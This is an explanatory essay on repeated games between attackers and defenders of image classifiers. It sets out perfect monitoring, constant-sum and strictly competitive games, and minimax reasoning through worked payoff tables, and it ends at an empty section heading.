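# Perfect monitoring and constant-sum payoffs in repeated games between attackers and defenders of machine-learning models

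## Repeated games, monitoring and constant sums

A repeated game is a mathematical model of people, firms or programs that meet repeatedly in the same situation and can react to what happened in earlier meetings. Economists use repeated games to study long relationships, such as collusion among firms. Machine-learning researchers use them to model attack and defence, where an attacker keeps sending a trained model inputs meant to make it err, and a defender keeps changing settings to stop the attacks from working.

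Repeated-game models of attackers and defenders often assume perfect monitoring and constant-sum payoffs. Under perfect monitoring, each side sees what the other did in earlier rounds. In a constant-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. When both hold, a defender can work out from its own result how well an attack went for the attacker. Real attackers and defenders only sometimes meet both assumptions.

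### One round of attack and defence

An attacker and a defender might compete over an online service that labels photographs. The service uses a classifier, here a trained neural network, to assign a probability to every possible label, and returns the most probable one. The attacker has a picture of a cat and wants the service to return any other label, so it changes the pixels slightly before sending the picture in. The defender transforms each incoming picture before it is classified, hoping to undo the change. *R2-B2* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a contest of this kind as the running example for its algorithm, which chooses actions in repeated games where each trial uses substantial resources.

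The attacker and the defender are the *players*, and an *action* is what a player chooses in a round. Real sets of actions are huge, but two each will do. The attacker can add speckle all over the picture or paste a small patch near its edge, and the defender can blur the picture or crop it. A *payoff* is the number that a player tries to make large. For the attacker, Dai and colleagues take the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any wrong label. The defender's payoff is the same number with a minus sign. With invented numbers, the attacker's payoffs might be these:

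| | Defender blurs | Defender crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker adds speckle | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attacker pastes a patch | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The attacker earns 0.6 with the patch against the blur and 0.2 with speckle. The patch is therefore its *best response* to the blur, the action with the highest payoff against a given action or strategy of the opponent. Speckle is the best response to the crop. The defender's best responses are to blur against speckle and crop against the patch, so in every cell of the table one of the two players could earn more by switching actions.

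That puts a predictable player at a disadvantage, so a player may prefer a *mixed strategy*, which is a set of probabilities for choosing its actions at random. Its payoff is then the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Tewolde and Conitzer's *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* defines best responses using this average. Suppose the defender blurs with probability 0.6 and crops with probability 0.4. The attacker then earns an average of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4 from speckle and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 from the patch. Both are best responses, so the attacker gains nothing by favouring either.

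### The same round, again and again

A *stage game* consists of the players, their actions and their payoff functions. A payoff function gives a player's payoff for every combination of actions; the table is an example. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same stage game round after round. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture slides, stresses that the rounds are connected only by information, in that players can base their actions on what they know about earlier rounds. Players usually care about the sum of their payoffs over all rounds, with later rounds counting somewhat less.

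A player's *history* is the record of what that player has seen of past rounds. In Wolitzky's formal model, it consists of the player's own past actions and the signals the player received about everyone else's. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action, or a mixed one, to every history the player might have. For example, a defender's strategy could be to blur in the first round and after that use whatever works best against the most frequent attack so far. A defender with no record of past attacks can't follow this rule. So what the players see partly determines which strategies they have, even when the stage game stays the same.

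### Monitoring, information and completeness

Three terms from game theory sound nearly alike and are easy to mix up.

- *Perfect monitoring* concerns the past. After each round, every player sees all the actions that the players took.
- *Perfect information* concerns the present. A player who moves knows every move already made, so a defender with perfect information sees the altered picture before it chooses a transformation.
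- *Complete information* concerns the rules. The definition in EconPort's *The difference between Complete and Incomplete Information*, an entry in an online economics handbook, is that all players know all the other players' payoffs for every possible combination of actions.

(In the full textbook sense, perfect information about a whole repeated game would take in the earlier rounds too, and so would include perfect monitoring. For attack and defence the narrower reading, about the round now in progress, is the more useful one.)

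A single round, with small changes, can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose the attacker and defender move simultaneously, and neither has seen the payoff table. The service then publishes a log entry showing that the attacker played speckle and the defender played blur. Monitoring is perfect because both now know which moves were played. But neither saw the other's move in time to respond to it, and neither knows the payoffs in the other three cells of the table. Dai and colleagues assume roughly this setting, with simultaneous moves and payoff functions that the players must learn by trial and error.

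Suppose instead that the attacker moves first, and the defender inspects the image, finds speckle and chooses the blur. The attacker sees only the returned label, which either transformation could have produced. The round has perfect information because the defender, the only player responding to a move, saw that move, but monitoring is imperfect because the attacker starts the next round without knowing which transformation the defender used. Both players may still not know the payoff functions.

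Finally, suppose both players have the payoff table, choose simultaneously, and see no logs or results until the last round is over. They have complete information, so they can work out a best response to anything the opponent might do, but during play they can't observe the opponent's current or past moves.

Perfect monitoring does not determine the order of moves or whether the players know each other's goals.

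### Two meanings of perfect monitoring

In standard game theory, perfect monitoring concerns only actions. Wolitzky defines it formally as the case where the signal each player receives after a round is the list of actions taken. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, calls the same idea "full monitoring", where all players learn everyone's moves after each stage, before the next begins. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, describes players as observing the outcomes of all past periods, but also contrasts this with games in which players can't directly observe each other's actions.

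Dai and colleagues use the term in a stronger sense, in which every player has access to the entire history of play, including all the actions selected and all the payoffs each player observed.

Game theorists leave payoffs out of the record because including them would add no information. In Sorin's framework, the players know the stage game, so anyone who sees the actions can look up the payoffs. For example, a defender who has the table above and learns that the last round was patch against crop knows that the attacker earned 0.1.

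Without a known payoff table, the defender can see that the round was patch against crop but can't tell what payoff the attacker received. In the model of Dai and colleagues, neither player knows even its own payoff function at the start. After each round, each player receives a noisy measurement of its own payoff for only the pair of actions just played, and fits a statistical estimate of the whole function to its measurements so far. Seeing the attacker's measurements as well as its actions therefore gives the defender information that the standard definition of perfect monitoring doesn't include.

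Whether a player needs that extra piece depends on how it reasons. Dai and colleagues sort players by *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player draws its action from a probability distribution without reasoning about the opponent. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

A level-1 defender has to know the attacker's level-0 strategy. It also needs the attacker's past actions, which it pairs with its own measurements to estimate its own payoff function. Dai and colleagues state that level 1 doesn't require the opponent's observed payoffs. A level-2 defender must reproduce the calculation that a level-1 attacker would make, which depends on the attacker's estimate of its own payoff function. The attacker fitted that estimate to payoffs that only it measured, so the defender must either see those payoffs or, in a constant-sum game,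 compute them from its own.

### When players see only signals

Under *imperfect monitoring*, players see signals that depend on the actions, usually with some noise, instead of the actions themselves. If everyone sees the same signal, monitoring is *public*. In Wolitzky's example, each firm in a market decides how much to produce and then sees the common price. Ozdaglar notes of the same example that a low price may mean that a rival produced a lot or just that demand was weak. Under *private* monitoring, each player may get its own signal. Wolitzky's example is firms that set prices and then see only their own sales.

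In the photograph service, monitoring is public and noisy if the players learn only a daily error rate from a public status page, because the rate rises both when attacks succeed and when honest customers upload bad pictures. If the attacker instead sees the labels that come back and the defender sees its own traffic logs, monitoring is private. Private monitoring seems a lot closer to how such services operate.

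A laboratory experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* varied only the monitoring. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating) with perfect, public or private monitoring. They sustained cooperation under all three but used different strategies. The change in strategies is relevant to attackers and defenders, but the cooperation has little to do with them because the prisoner's dilemma is not constant-sum.

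It is less obvious whether to assume that players observe their own payoffs. Wolitzky considers this assumption natural in most applications, but points out that a payoff then becomes another signal. For example, suppose the defender of the photograph service knows the payoff table, has just blurred a picture and measures a payoff of −0.6. The defender can infer, without any monitoring, that the attacker used the patch, since speckle would have given −0.2.

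Models of public monitoring usually prevent payoffs from revealing extra information by assuming that a player's realised payoff depends only on its own action and the public signal. The stage-game payoff is then the average of these realised payoffs over the possible signals. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*, notes that without this restriction a payoff could give a player private information. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, instead uses payoffs as a source of information. Each player in that model sees its own payoff but not its neighbours' actions, and the payoffs are sensitive enough to reveal when a single player deviates.

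Observing one's own payoff is a separate assumption. Sorin, for example, reports one result under the added condition that outcomes with different payoffs for a player also produce different signals for that player. This condition is somewhat restrictive for a defender. To compute the payoff used by Dai and colleagues, the defender has to know which labels are wrong for a given picture, and an anonymous upload doesn't include the correct label.

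### Constant sums and zero sums

A two-player game is *constant-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number c: u₁(a) + u₂(a) = c for every pair of actions a, where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoff functions. If c is 0, the game is *zero-sum*. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Course*, consider "constant-sum" the more proper name for games usually called zero-sum, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Dai and colleagues call their image game constant-sum, and it is also zero-sum because the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

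The looseness does no harm because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change which choice is best. Suppose the attacker's and defender's payoffs always add up to 1, and against speckle the defender gets 0.8 from blurring and 0.3 from cropping. Subtracting 1 from the defender's payoffs gives −0.2 and −0.7, so blurring is still better by 0.5. The same holds for mixed strategies, because their probabilities add up to 1 and so every average also drops by exactly 1.

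Tewolde and Conitzer show that, in general, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on what the opponents do, doesn't change the player's best responses. They also prove that no other transformations preserve best responses in every game, among those that treat each player's payoff in each outcome separately.

This rule covers more games than the definition of a constant sum does. Suppose customer complaints lower the defender's payoff by a further 0.3 whenever the attacker uses the patch, whichever transformation the defender chooses. The defender's payoffs against the patch become −0.9 for blurring and −0.4 for cropping, so it should still crop. The two players' payoffs now add up to −0.3 when the attacker uses the patch and to 0 when it uses speckle, so the game is no longer constant-sum, but both players have the same best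 responses as before.

The constant sum is also a sum of payoffs, not of money or goods. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* argues that a transfer can be zero-sum in resources but far from zero-sum in what it is worth to the two parties. For example, an attacker who steals $100 worth of computing time may gain more or less value than the service loses.

### Four questions about any model of attack and defence

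To find out what a particular model takes for granted, or whether a particular service fits it, one can ask:

1. **Are past moves seen?** The answer may differ between the players. A defender that stores every picture it receives has the attacker's actions on file, while the attacker may never learn which transformation the defender used.
2. **Is the current move seen before the reply?** A defender that looks at the altered picture first can respond to the attack in front of it, and has less need to predict one.
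3. **Can the defender measure its own payoff?** It may know exactly which picture came in and what label went out, and still not know whether the label was right.
4. **Do the payoffs mirror each other?** They do if the attacker wants any wrong label and the defender wants none. If the attacker also pays for each query, or wants one particular wrong label, the sum can vary from one pair of actions to the next.

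## Working out the attacker's payoff from the defender's own

Let a stand for the attack, d for the defence, and u_A and u_D for the two players' payoffs. In a constant-sum game, u_A(a, d) + u_D(a, d) = c for every pair of actions, so

u_A(a, d) = c − u_D(a, d).

A defender that has measured its own payoff can therefore get the attacker's by subtraction. If the payoffs in the photograph service add up to 1 and the defender earned 0.4, the attacker earned 0.6. The defender doesn't need to know which attack it faced.

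The defender can use the attacker's payoff to predict the attacker in later rounds only if the defender knows which pair of actions produced it. A payoff of 0.6, for example, must be matched to a pair such as patch against blur, so the defender needs a record of past actions. With that record and the attacker's payoffs found by subtraction, the defender has roughly what Dai and colleagues mean by perfect monitoring.

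The defender has to know c to do the subtraction. Dai and colleagues use two values: the defender's payoff is minus the attacker's in their main text (c = 0) and 1 minus the attacker's in their appendix (c = 1). A defender that used the wrong value would get every attacker payoff wrong by exactly 1. This is mostly harmless because the attacker's ranking of its own actions stays the same. But the error matters if the defender wants to know whether attacking is worthwhile for the attacker. It can also matter if the defender simulates a learning attacker that gives untried actions a default value, because the error shifts the tried actions relative to that default.

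The defender also has to measure its own payoff, which in the photograph service means knowing the correct label. In some models of attack and defence the defender never sees its own payoff, so it cannot calculate the attacker's by subtracting its own from the constant sum.

Finally, the sum has to be the same for every pair of actions. This condition is the hardest to check because the defender can't detect a violation from its own measurements, however many it collects, though the attacker's behaviour might reveal one. If the attacker keeps choosing attacks that appear from the subtraction to give it a low payoff, then either the sum isn't constant or the attacker is choosing badly.

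### One round with noise

In the model of Dai and colleagues, the defender reads y_D = u_D + e_D and the attacker reads y_A = u_A + e_A, where e_D and e_A are separate draws of noise that average out to zero. Subtracting the defender's reading from c gives

c − y_D = u_A − e_D.

This is an unbiased estimate of the attacker's true payoff. But the attacker doesn't know its true payoff either, and acts on its reading y_A. The gap between the attacker's reading and the defender's estimate is

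y_A − (c − y_D) = e_A + e_D,

so it contains both players' errors.

Suppose that c = 1 and that, in one round, the attacker pastes a patch and the defender blurs. The attacker's true payoff is 0.6 and the defender's is 0.4. If the defender's error is +0.05, it reads its own payoff as 0.45 and concludes that the attacker earned 0.55. If the attacker's error is +0.08, it reads its own payoff as 0.68. The defender's estimate is then 0.05 below the attacker's true payoff and 0.13 below the number that the attacker will use.

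Errors of this size can reverse a prediction. Suppose the attacker has tried two patches against the blur, with true payoffs of 0.60 and 0.55, but read them as 0.58 and 0.63. It prefers the second patch, which is worse. The defender, whose own readings were 0.42 and 0.44, estimates the attacker's payoffs at 0.58 and 0.56 and expects it to choose the first. The defender's prediction is wrong because its estimates are more accurate than the attacker's readings and rank the patches correctly.

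A level-2 defender has this problem because it has to reproduce the attacker's calculation. In the algorithm of Dai and colleagues, a player rates each pair of actions by its estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, which leads the player to try actions it knows little about. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a best guess and a margin of error. If the model's settings stay fixed, the margin of error depends only on which pairs of actions the attacker has tried, so a defender that has the record of actions and knows the settings can compute the bonus exactly. It can't compute the best guess, which depends on the attacker's readings, because it doesn't have them. In their image experiments, Dai and colleagues also re-tune the settings to the readings after every ten rounds, so the bonus comes to depend on the readings too.

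If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the defender's estimate typically differs from the attacker's true payoff by about 0.10 and from the attacker's reading by about 0.14. Both differences shrink as the players repeat the same pair of actions, but the algorithm is meant for games in which every trial uses a lot of resources, so there may be few repeats. If both players compute their payoffs from the same measurement, such as one set of probabilities returned by the classifier, then e_A = −e_D and the defender recovers the attacker's reading exactly.

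### When opposed interests amount to a constant sum

Whether a sum is constant depends partly on units. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, which doesn't affect anyone's choices, can turn a constant sum into a varying one. If the attacker counts in percentage points, its payoffs in the photograph service become 20, 70, 60 and 10. The defender's are still 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so the sums range from 10.9 to 70.3. The defender can still work out the attacker's payoff, as u_A = 100 × (1 − u_D). For this, the attacker's payoff must be a falling straight-line function of the defender's, and a constant sum is the case where the slope is −1.

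The two-player games in which this holds are the *strictly competitive* ones. In these games, if both players change their mixed strategies, either both average payoffs stay the same, or one rises and the other falls. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves that every such game is zero-sum up to a positive rescaling of one player's payoffs and the addition of a constant.

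Game theorists relied on this result for decades before anyone published a proof. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace it to the 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, where Luce and Raiffa used it to justify studying only zero-sum games when interests conflict. Aumann stated it in a 1987 survey, also without proof. Adler and colleagues proved it for games with finitely many actions, and Raimondo extended it in 2023 to games where each player picks a number from an interval. Khan and colleagues prove it for any two-player game in which players can mix strategies and the payoff from a mix is the weighted average of the payoffs from the strategies in it.

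One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues needs little more than averages. It compares the attacker's payoff with the defender's loss, −u_D, in every cell of the payoff table:

1. The cell with the attacker's highest payoff must also have the defender's highest loss. If the loss were higher in some other cell, moving there would hurt the defender without helping the attacker, which strict competition rules out. The same goes for the lowest payoff and the lowest loss.
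2. Rescale both sets of numbers so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Suppose the rescaled numbers still differ somewhere, and pick the cell where they differ most. By mixing the actions that lead to the lowest and highest cells, the players can produce any average attacker payoff between 0 and 1, including the attacker's payoff in the chosen cell.
4. The attacker is then indifferent between the mixture and the chosen cell, so the defender must be indifferent too. It follows that payoff and loss differ by as much on average over the mixture as they do in the chosen cell. But the mixture puts some weight on the highest cell, where they don't differ at all, so the average difference must be smaller than the largest one. This is a contradiction, so payoff and loss agree everywhere.

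Khan and colleagues give a shorter argument that uses a 1978 theorem by Fishburn and Roberts. In a strictly competitive game, u_D and −u_A rank all pairs of strategies in the same order. By the theorem, if two scales for the same ranking both take expected values over each player's mixed strategies, they can differ only in their zero point and unit size.

The rescaling has an explicit formula, which Garrido-Lucero and Laraki (2025), in *General Matching Games*, use to convert strictly competitive games into zero-sum ones. In the notation used here, it is

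u_A = min u_A + (max u_A − min u_A) × (max u_D − u_D) / (max u_D − min u_D),

where the minima and maxima run over the whole payoff table. For the attacker that counts in percentage points, a defender payoff of 0.4 gives 10 + 60 × (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 60, as it should.

The defender therefore has to know the attacker's best and worst possible payoffs as well as its own. It doesn't need these values if it only wants to predict the attacker's choices. Any positive rescaling of the attacker's payoff leads to the same choices, so in a strictly competitive game the defender can use −u_D in its place.

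### Opposed rankings are not enough

The theorem requires the players to disagree about lotteries as well as about certain outcomes. Suppose an attack on the service can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Partial breach | 5 | −2 |
| Full breach | 10 | −10 |

The attacker and defender rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order, but both prefer a certain partial breach to a gamble with a 30% chance of a full breach and a 70% chance of a block. The attacker gets 5 from the partial breach and an average of 3 from the gamble, while the defender gets −2 from the partial breach and an average of −3 from the gamble.

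The proof by Adler and colleagues fails here because it requires both players to be indifferent between a partial breach and the same chance of a full one. The attacker is indifferent at a 50% chance and the defender at 20%, so both prefer the partial breach at any probability in between.

Suppose the attacker in an ordinary game can be cautious, which always leads to a partial breach, or bold, which leads to a full breach under one configuration of the service and to a block under another. The defender runs the vulnerable configuration 30% of the time. If it assumes that the game is zero-sum, it treats the attacker's gain as equal to its own loss and calculates that the attacker's expected payoff is 2 for caution and 3 for boldness. It therefore prepares for the bold attack, but the attacker chooses the cautious one.

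Averages mislead the defender as well. If three attacks in ten lead to a full breach and the rest fail, the defender loses 3 per round and the attacker gains 3. If seven attacks in eight lead to a partial breach and the eighth to a full one, the defender again loses 3 per round, but the attacker gains about 5.6. A defender that tracks only its average loss can't tell these two cases apart. To work out the attacker's payoff correctly, it would have to identify the outcome of each round and know how much the attacker values each outcome.

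Adler and colleagues mention that one older definition of strict competition considers only pure strategies, and they call the larger class of games that results "of no interest". That may be fair for the mathematics, but many people probably have this class in mind when they say that an attacker and a defender have opposite goals. Khan and colleagues warn that opposed rankings don't generally stay opposed when players mix strategies.

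### Costs that only one side bears

Attacks and defences also cost something to carry out, and some models of attack and defence include these costs. Let g(a, d) be the damage done, which the attacker gains and the defender loses. Let F(d) be the defender's cost of using defence d, and H(a) the attacker's cost of using attack a. Then

u_D = −g(a, d) − F(d) and u_A = g(a, d) − H(a).

The payoffs add up to −F(d) − H(a), which varies with the actions.

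It is still possible to turn this into a zero-sum game without changing either player's choices. By the textbook rule that Tewolde restates, an amount that depends only on the opponent's action doesn't affect a player's best responses, so F(d) can go into the attacker's payoff and H(a) into the defender's. The new payoffs are

v_A = g(a, d) − H(a) + F(d) and v_D = −g(a, d) − F(d) + H(a),

and they add up to zero.

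For an example, let g be the attacker's payoffs from the photograph service. Blurring costs the defender 0.1, because it also spoils some honest customers' pictures, and designing a patch costs the attacker 0.2. Cropping and speckle are free. Each cell shows the attacker's payoff and then the defender's:

| | Defender blurs | Defender crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker adds speckle | 0.2, −0.3 | 0.7, −0.7 |
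| Attacker pastes a patch | 0.4, −0.7 | −0.1, −0.1 |

After the change, the attacker's payoffs are 0.3 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.5 and −0.1 in the bottom row, and the defender's are the same numbers with the opposite sign. In this zero-sum game the defender should blur with probability 0.8, and the attacker should use speckle with probability 0.6. Each strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The pair is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game with costs.

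The payoffs, though, belong to different games. In the zero-sum version the attacker earns 0.38 on average and the defender loses 0.38. In the original game the attacker earns 0.30 and the defender loses 0.46. A defender that reads the attacker's gain off its own loss overstates it by 0.16. In general,

−u_D = u_A + F(d) + H(a),

so −u_D is too high by the sum of both costs.

The defender's own cost, F(d), causes less trouble than the attacker's cost, H(a). The defender knows F(d) and can subtract it, and forgetting to do so doesn't change its prediction of the attacker's choice. H(a) does affect that choice. Suppose the defender blurs with probability 0.7. The attacker gains 0.35 on average from speckle and 0.25 from the patch, so it uses speckle. The defender loses 0.42 on average against speckle and 0.52 against the patch, so if it takes its losses for the attacker's gains, it wrongly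 expects the patch.

Perfect monitoring of actions doesn't reveal H(a), because the defender can see that the attacker used a patch without knowing how much effort the patch took. So the game with costs can be solved as a zero-sum game only by someone who knows H(a), which the defender can't learn from its own payoffs.

### Strategically zero-sum games

In *Strategically zero-sum games*, Moulin and Vial (1978) named the games that one can convert in this way. They consider schemes in which a go-between recommends actions to both players, and equilibria in which each player uses all its actions with positive probability. They show that strategically zero-sum games are exactly the games in which no scheme from a large family of this type can improve on any such equilibrium. This seems a reasonable way to make precise the idea that two players are real opponents.

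*On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives a test for whether a game is strategically zero-sum. It is if, for some positive number γ, γ times the attacker's payoff plus the defender's payoff splits into a part that depends only on the attack and a part that depends only on the defence. With private costs, γ = 1 works, since the sum is −H(a) − F(d). The paper's algorithm finds a suitable γ, or shows that none exists, in a number of steps proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. If there is one, a linear program can then solve the equivalent zero-sum game, whereas finding an equilibrium is computationally hard for two-player games in general.

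Strictly competitive games are a proper subclass of strategically zero-sum games. The game with the cautious and the bold attack isn't strictly competitive, since both players can prefer the same outcome. But its payoffs add up to 3 whenever the attacker is cautious and to 0 whenever it is bold, so the sum depends only on the attack and the game is strategically zero-sum. Heyman and Gupta call games like this "row-constant", and one can find their equilibrium strategies by keeping the attacker's payoffs and assigning the defender the negative of them. The defender in the example mistakenly kept its own payoffs and assigned the attacker the negative of those, which removed the attacker's extra reason for caution.

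*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes the class another way, writing each such game as a zero-sum game plus a "non-strategic" game. In the example with costs, the non-strategic part is −F(d) for the attacker and −H(a) for the defender, amounts that each player receives but can't influence. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) uses a test that flips the sign of one player's payoffs. The original game was strategically zero-sum if a single function then tracks what each player gains by switching actions, up to changes that don't affect the players' choices. For the game with costs, that function is g(a, d) + F(d) − H(a). The attacker tries to raise it and the defender tries to lower it, although neither player's payoff is equal to it.

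These conversions preserve choices and equilibria but not the players' payoffs. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing equilibrium play with *maximin* play, in which a player picks the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. Maximin strategies are equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games but needn't be in other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games with the same best responses in which two maximin players do as well as in a chosen equilibrium or, under further conditions, strictly better.

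Maximin play is useful to a defender because it requires only the defender's own payoffs. In the game with costs, the defender's maximin strategy is to blur with probability 0.6. This guarantees an average payoff of −0.46 whatever the attacker does, the same as the defender earns in equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy of blurring with probability 0.8 yields −0.58 if the attacker always uses the patch. So in this example, a defender that can't work out the attacker's payoff can ignore it and still earn its equilibrium payoff, but it loses the chance to exploit an attacker whose next move it could have predicted.

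### When the two sides weigh the same outcome differently

Private costs are easy to move between the two players' payoffs because each depends on only one player's action, but differences in how much the players care about the same damage are not, since the damage depends on both actions.

Suppose the service has three customers, A, B and C, and each round the defender can check one customer's pictures by hand. An attack on the checked customer fails, and both players get 0. Otherwise the attacker gains 10, 5 or 5 for targeting A, B or C, and the defender loses 10, 2 or 5 respectively. Checking A when A is the target takes 10 from the attacker and saves the defender 10, while checking B when B is the target takes 5 from the attacker and saves the defender 2. Heyman and Gupta's test would need γ = 1 for A and γ = 0.4 for B, so no single γ works. Private costs can't account for the difference,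 because these amounts depend on whether the attack and the check fall on the same customer.

The defender can still subtract, but the result for the customer it values at 2 will be 2 instead of 5. It will tend to underrate the risk to that customer, who is worth more to the attacker than to the defender.

If the sum of the payoffs always stays within δ of c, the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoff, c − u_D, is wrong by at most δ. The attack that looks best under this estimate is then at most 2δ worse for the attacker than its true best response, though it could be a completely different attack. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses this kind of closeness to compute solutions by replacing a nearly zero-sum game with a sequence of zero-sum ones. A method like that is useful to an analyst who knows both players' payoff functions, but the defender knows only its own and cannot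 estimate δ from its own results.

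## What seeing the opponent's moves is worth

A record of past attacks helps a defender only if the attacker's earlier choices are a guide to its next one. Suppose an attacker has two attacks, a defender has two defences, and both players know how often each attack succeeds:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attack B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The attacker's payoff is the success rate and the defender's is minus the success rate, so the game is zero-sum. A defender that always uses defence 1 could lose to attack B 80% of the time, and one that always uses defence 2 could lose to attack A 60% of the time. The defender can do better by mixing the two. If it uses defence 1 with probability q, attack A succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.4q and attack B with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. These are equal at q = 1/3, where both attacks succeed 46.7% of the time. Any other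 q gives one of the attacks a higher rate, so the defender cannot guarantee a rate below 46.7%. This is the game's *minimax value*. In a zero-sum game, each side can secure this value by randomising well, whatever the other does.

The defender can hold the attacker to a 46.7% success rate without a record of past rounds, and having a record can't guarantee a lower rate. If the attacker uses attack A with probability 5/9, choosing independently each round, it succeeds 46.7% of the time against both defences. A defender with a log of 10,000 earlier attacks then does no better than a defender with no log.

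Monitoring helps against a predictable attacker. A defender who sees that the attacker always plays A can switch permanently to defence 1 and cut the success rate to 20%. If the attacker plays A 70% of the time, defence 1 cuts it to 38%. The minimax mix gives 46.7% in both cases, so monitoring lowers the success rate by 26.7 percentage points against the first attacker and 8.7 against the second. But the defender has to give up the minimax guarantee, because an attacker that changes to B succeeds 80% of the time while the defender relies on defence 1.

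### Threats and cooperation

Seeing the opponent's moves matters far more in repeated games where both players can gain by cooperating. Suppose a company copies data from an online service. If the company copies slowly and the service allows it, each earns 3 per round. If only one breaks this arrangement (the company by copying at full speed, or the service by blocking it), that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both break it, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round each player earns more by breaking the arrangement, whatever the other does.

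When the game repeats, each player can keep to the arrangement until it sees a breach and then abandon it permanently. A breach now earns 5 once and 1 per round afterwards, instead of 3 per round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, keeping the arrangement is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaching it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so a player gains nothing by breaching if δ is at least 0.5. This threat depends on monitoring because a player can't punish a breach it doesn't notice.

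Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem* because many of them knew it in the 1950s before anyone published it. Roughly, if the players see each other's moves and care enough about the future, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

In a zero-sum game, the players can't both gain by cooperating, and neither can threaten the other with a worse result than it already imposes in equilibrium. In the small game, the attacker can guarantee an average success rate of 46.7%, and the defender can prevent anything higher. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore has an average success rate of exactly 46.7%, however much the players see of each other's moves.

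### The zero-sum game as a worst case

The defender's mix is a maximin strategy, so it depends only on the defender's own payoffs. The ceiling of 46.7% therefore also holds for an attacker that pays for its queries, wants one particular wrong label or picks attacks at random. This seems to be the best reason to assume a zero-sum game when nobody knows the attacker's aims, although the assumption can make the defender more cautious than necessary.

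The guarantee depends on the table. It would fail if the success rates were wrong, or if the attacker had a third attack that succeeded 90% of the time against both defences. If some successful attacks harm the defender more than others, the table must list the defender's losses instead of success rates. The attacker must also choose its attack without knowing which defence the defender has drawn.

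### Why the order of moves stops mattering

If the players can't randomize, the order of moves matters a lot. A defender that had to reveal its choice first would pick defence 2, and the attacker would respond with A and succeed 60% of the time. If the attacker had to go first instead, it would pick B, and the defender would respond with defence 2, which limits the attacker's success rate to 30%.

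Mixed strategies close this gap if the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. A defender that announces one third for defence 1 concedes 46.7%, whichever attack follows. An attacker that announces 5/9 for attack A gets the same 46.7%, whichever defence follows. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, these two numbers are equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. A *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment, therefore has the same value as the simultaneous game.

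Pal and Vidal apply this reasoning to a classifier with two labels in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. The attacker and the defender simultaneously add small changes to the same picture, each within a fixed size limit. The attacker earns +1 if the label flips and −1 otherwise, and the defender earns the opposite. The attacker can tailor its change to each picture, while the defender must use the same change for all of them, though it may draw that change at random. Each player knows the other's strategy, including the probabilities in it.

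Pal and Vidal assume that the boundary between the two labels is straight near every picture. They then prove two things:

- The Fast Gradient Method, which pushes a picture by the full permitted distance straight towards the boundary, is a best response to every defence.
- The best response to that attack is to pick at random among the changes that protect the largest share of pictures. A change protects a picture if no permitted attack can then flip its label.

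The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the best change protects 70% of pictures, the attack succeeds on the other 30%, and the attacker's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, points out that the Nash, minimax and Stackelberg solutions coincide because the game is zero-sum, so the model doesn't need simultaneous moves. A simpler reason the order doesn't matter in this game is that the attacker has one attack that is best against every defence, so it gains nothing by learning the defence. Pal and Vidal also note that the defender does just as well using any one of the best changes as choosing among them at random.

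The equilibrium may not describe real classifiers very well. On pairs of handwritten digits, Pal and Vidal measured the accuracy of a straightened version of the classifier that fits their assumption. The Fast Gradient Method cut accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. Without the defence, a rival attack that takes many small steps cut accuracy only to 71.9%, as the theorem would suggest. But another NeurIPS reviewer observed that the rival attack is much stronger than the Fast Gradient Method when accuracy is measured on the actual classifier, and that the two measures differ by up to 37.9 percentage points. The same reviewer objected that many real defences, such as noise filters, depend on the input picture. Such a defender has some information about the attacker's current move before it replies, so the equality between moving first and moving second no longer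 applies.

### When the defender doesn't know the payoffs

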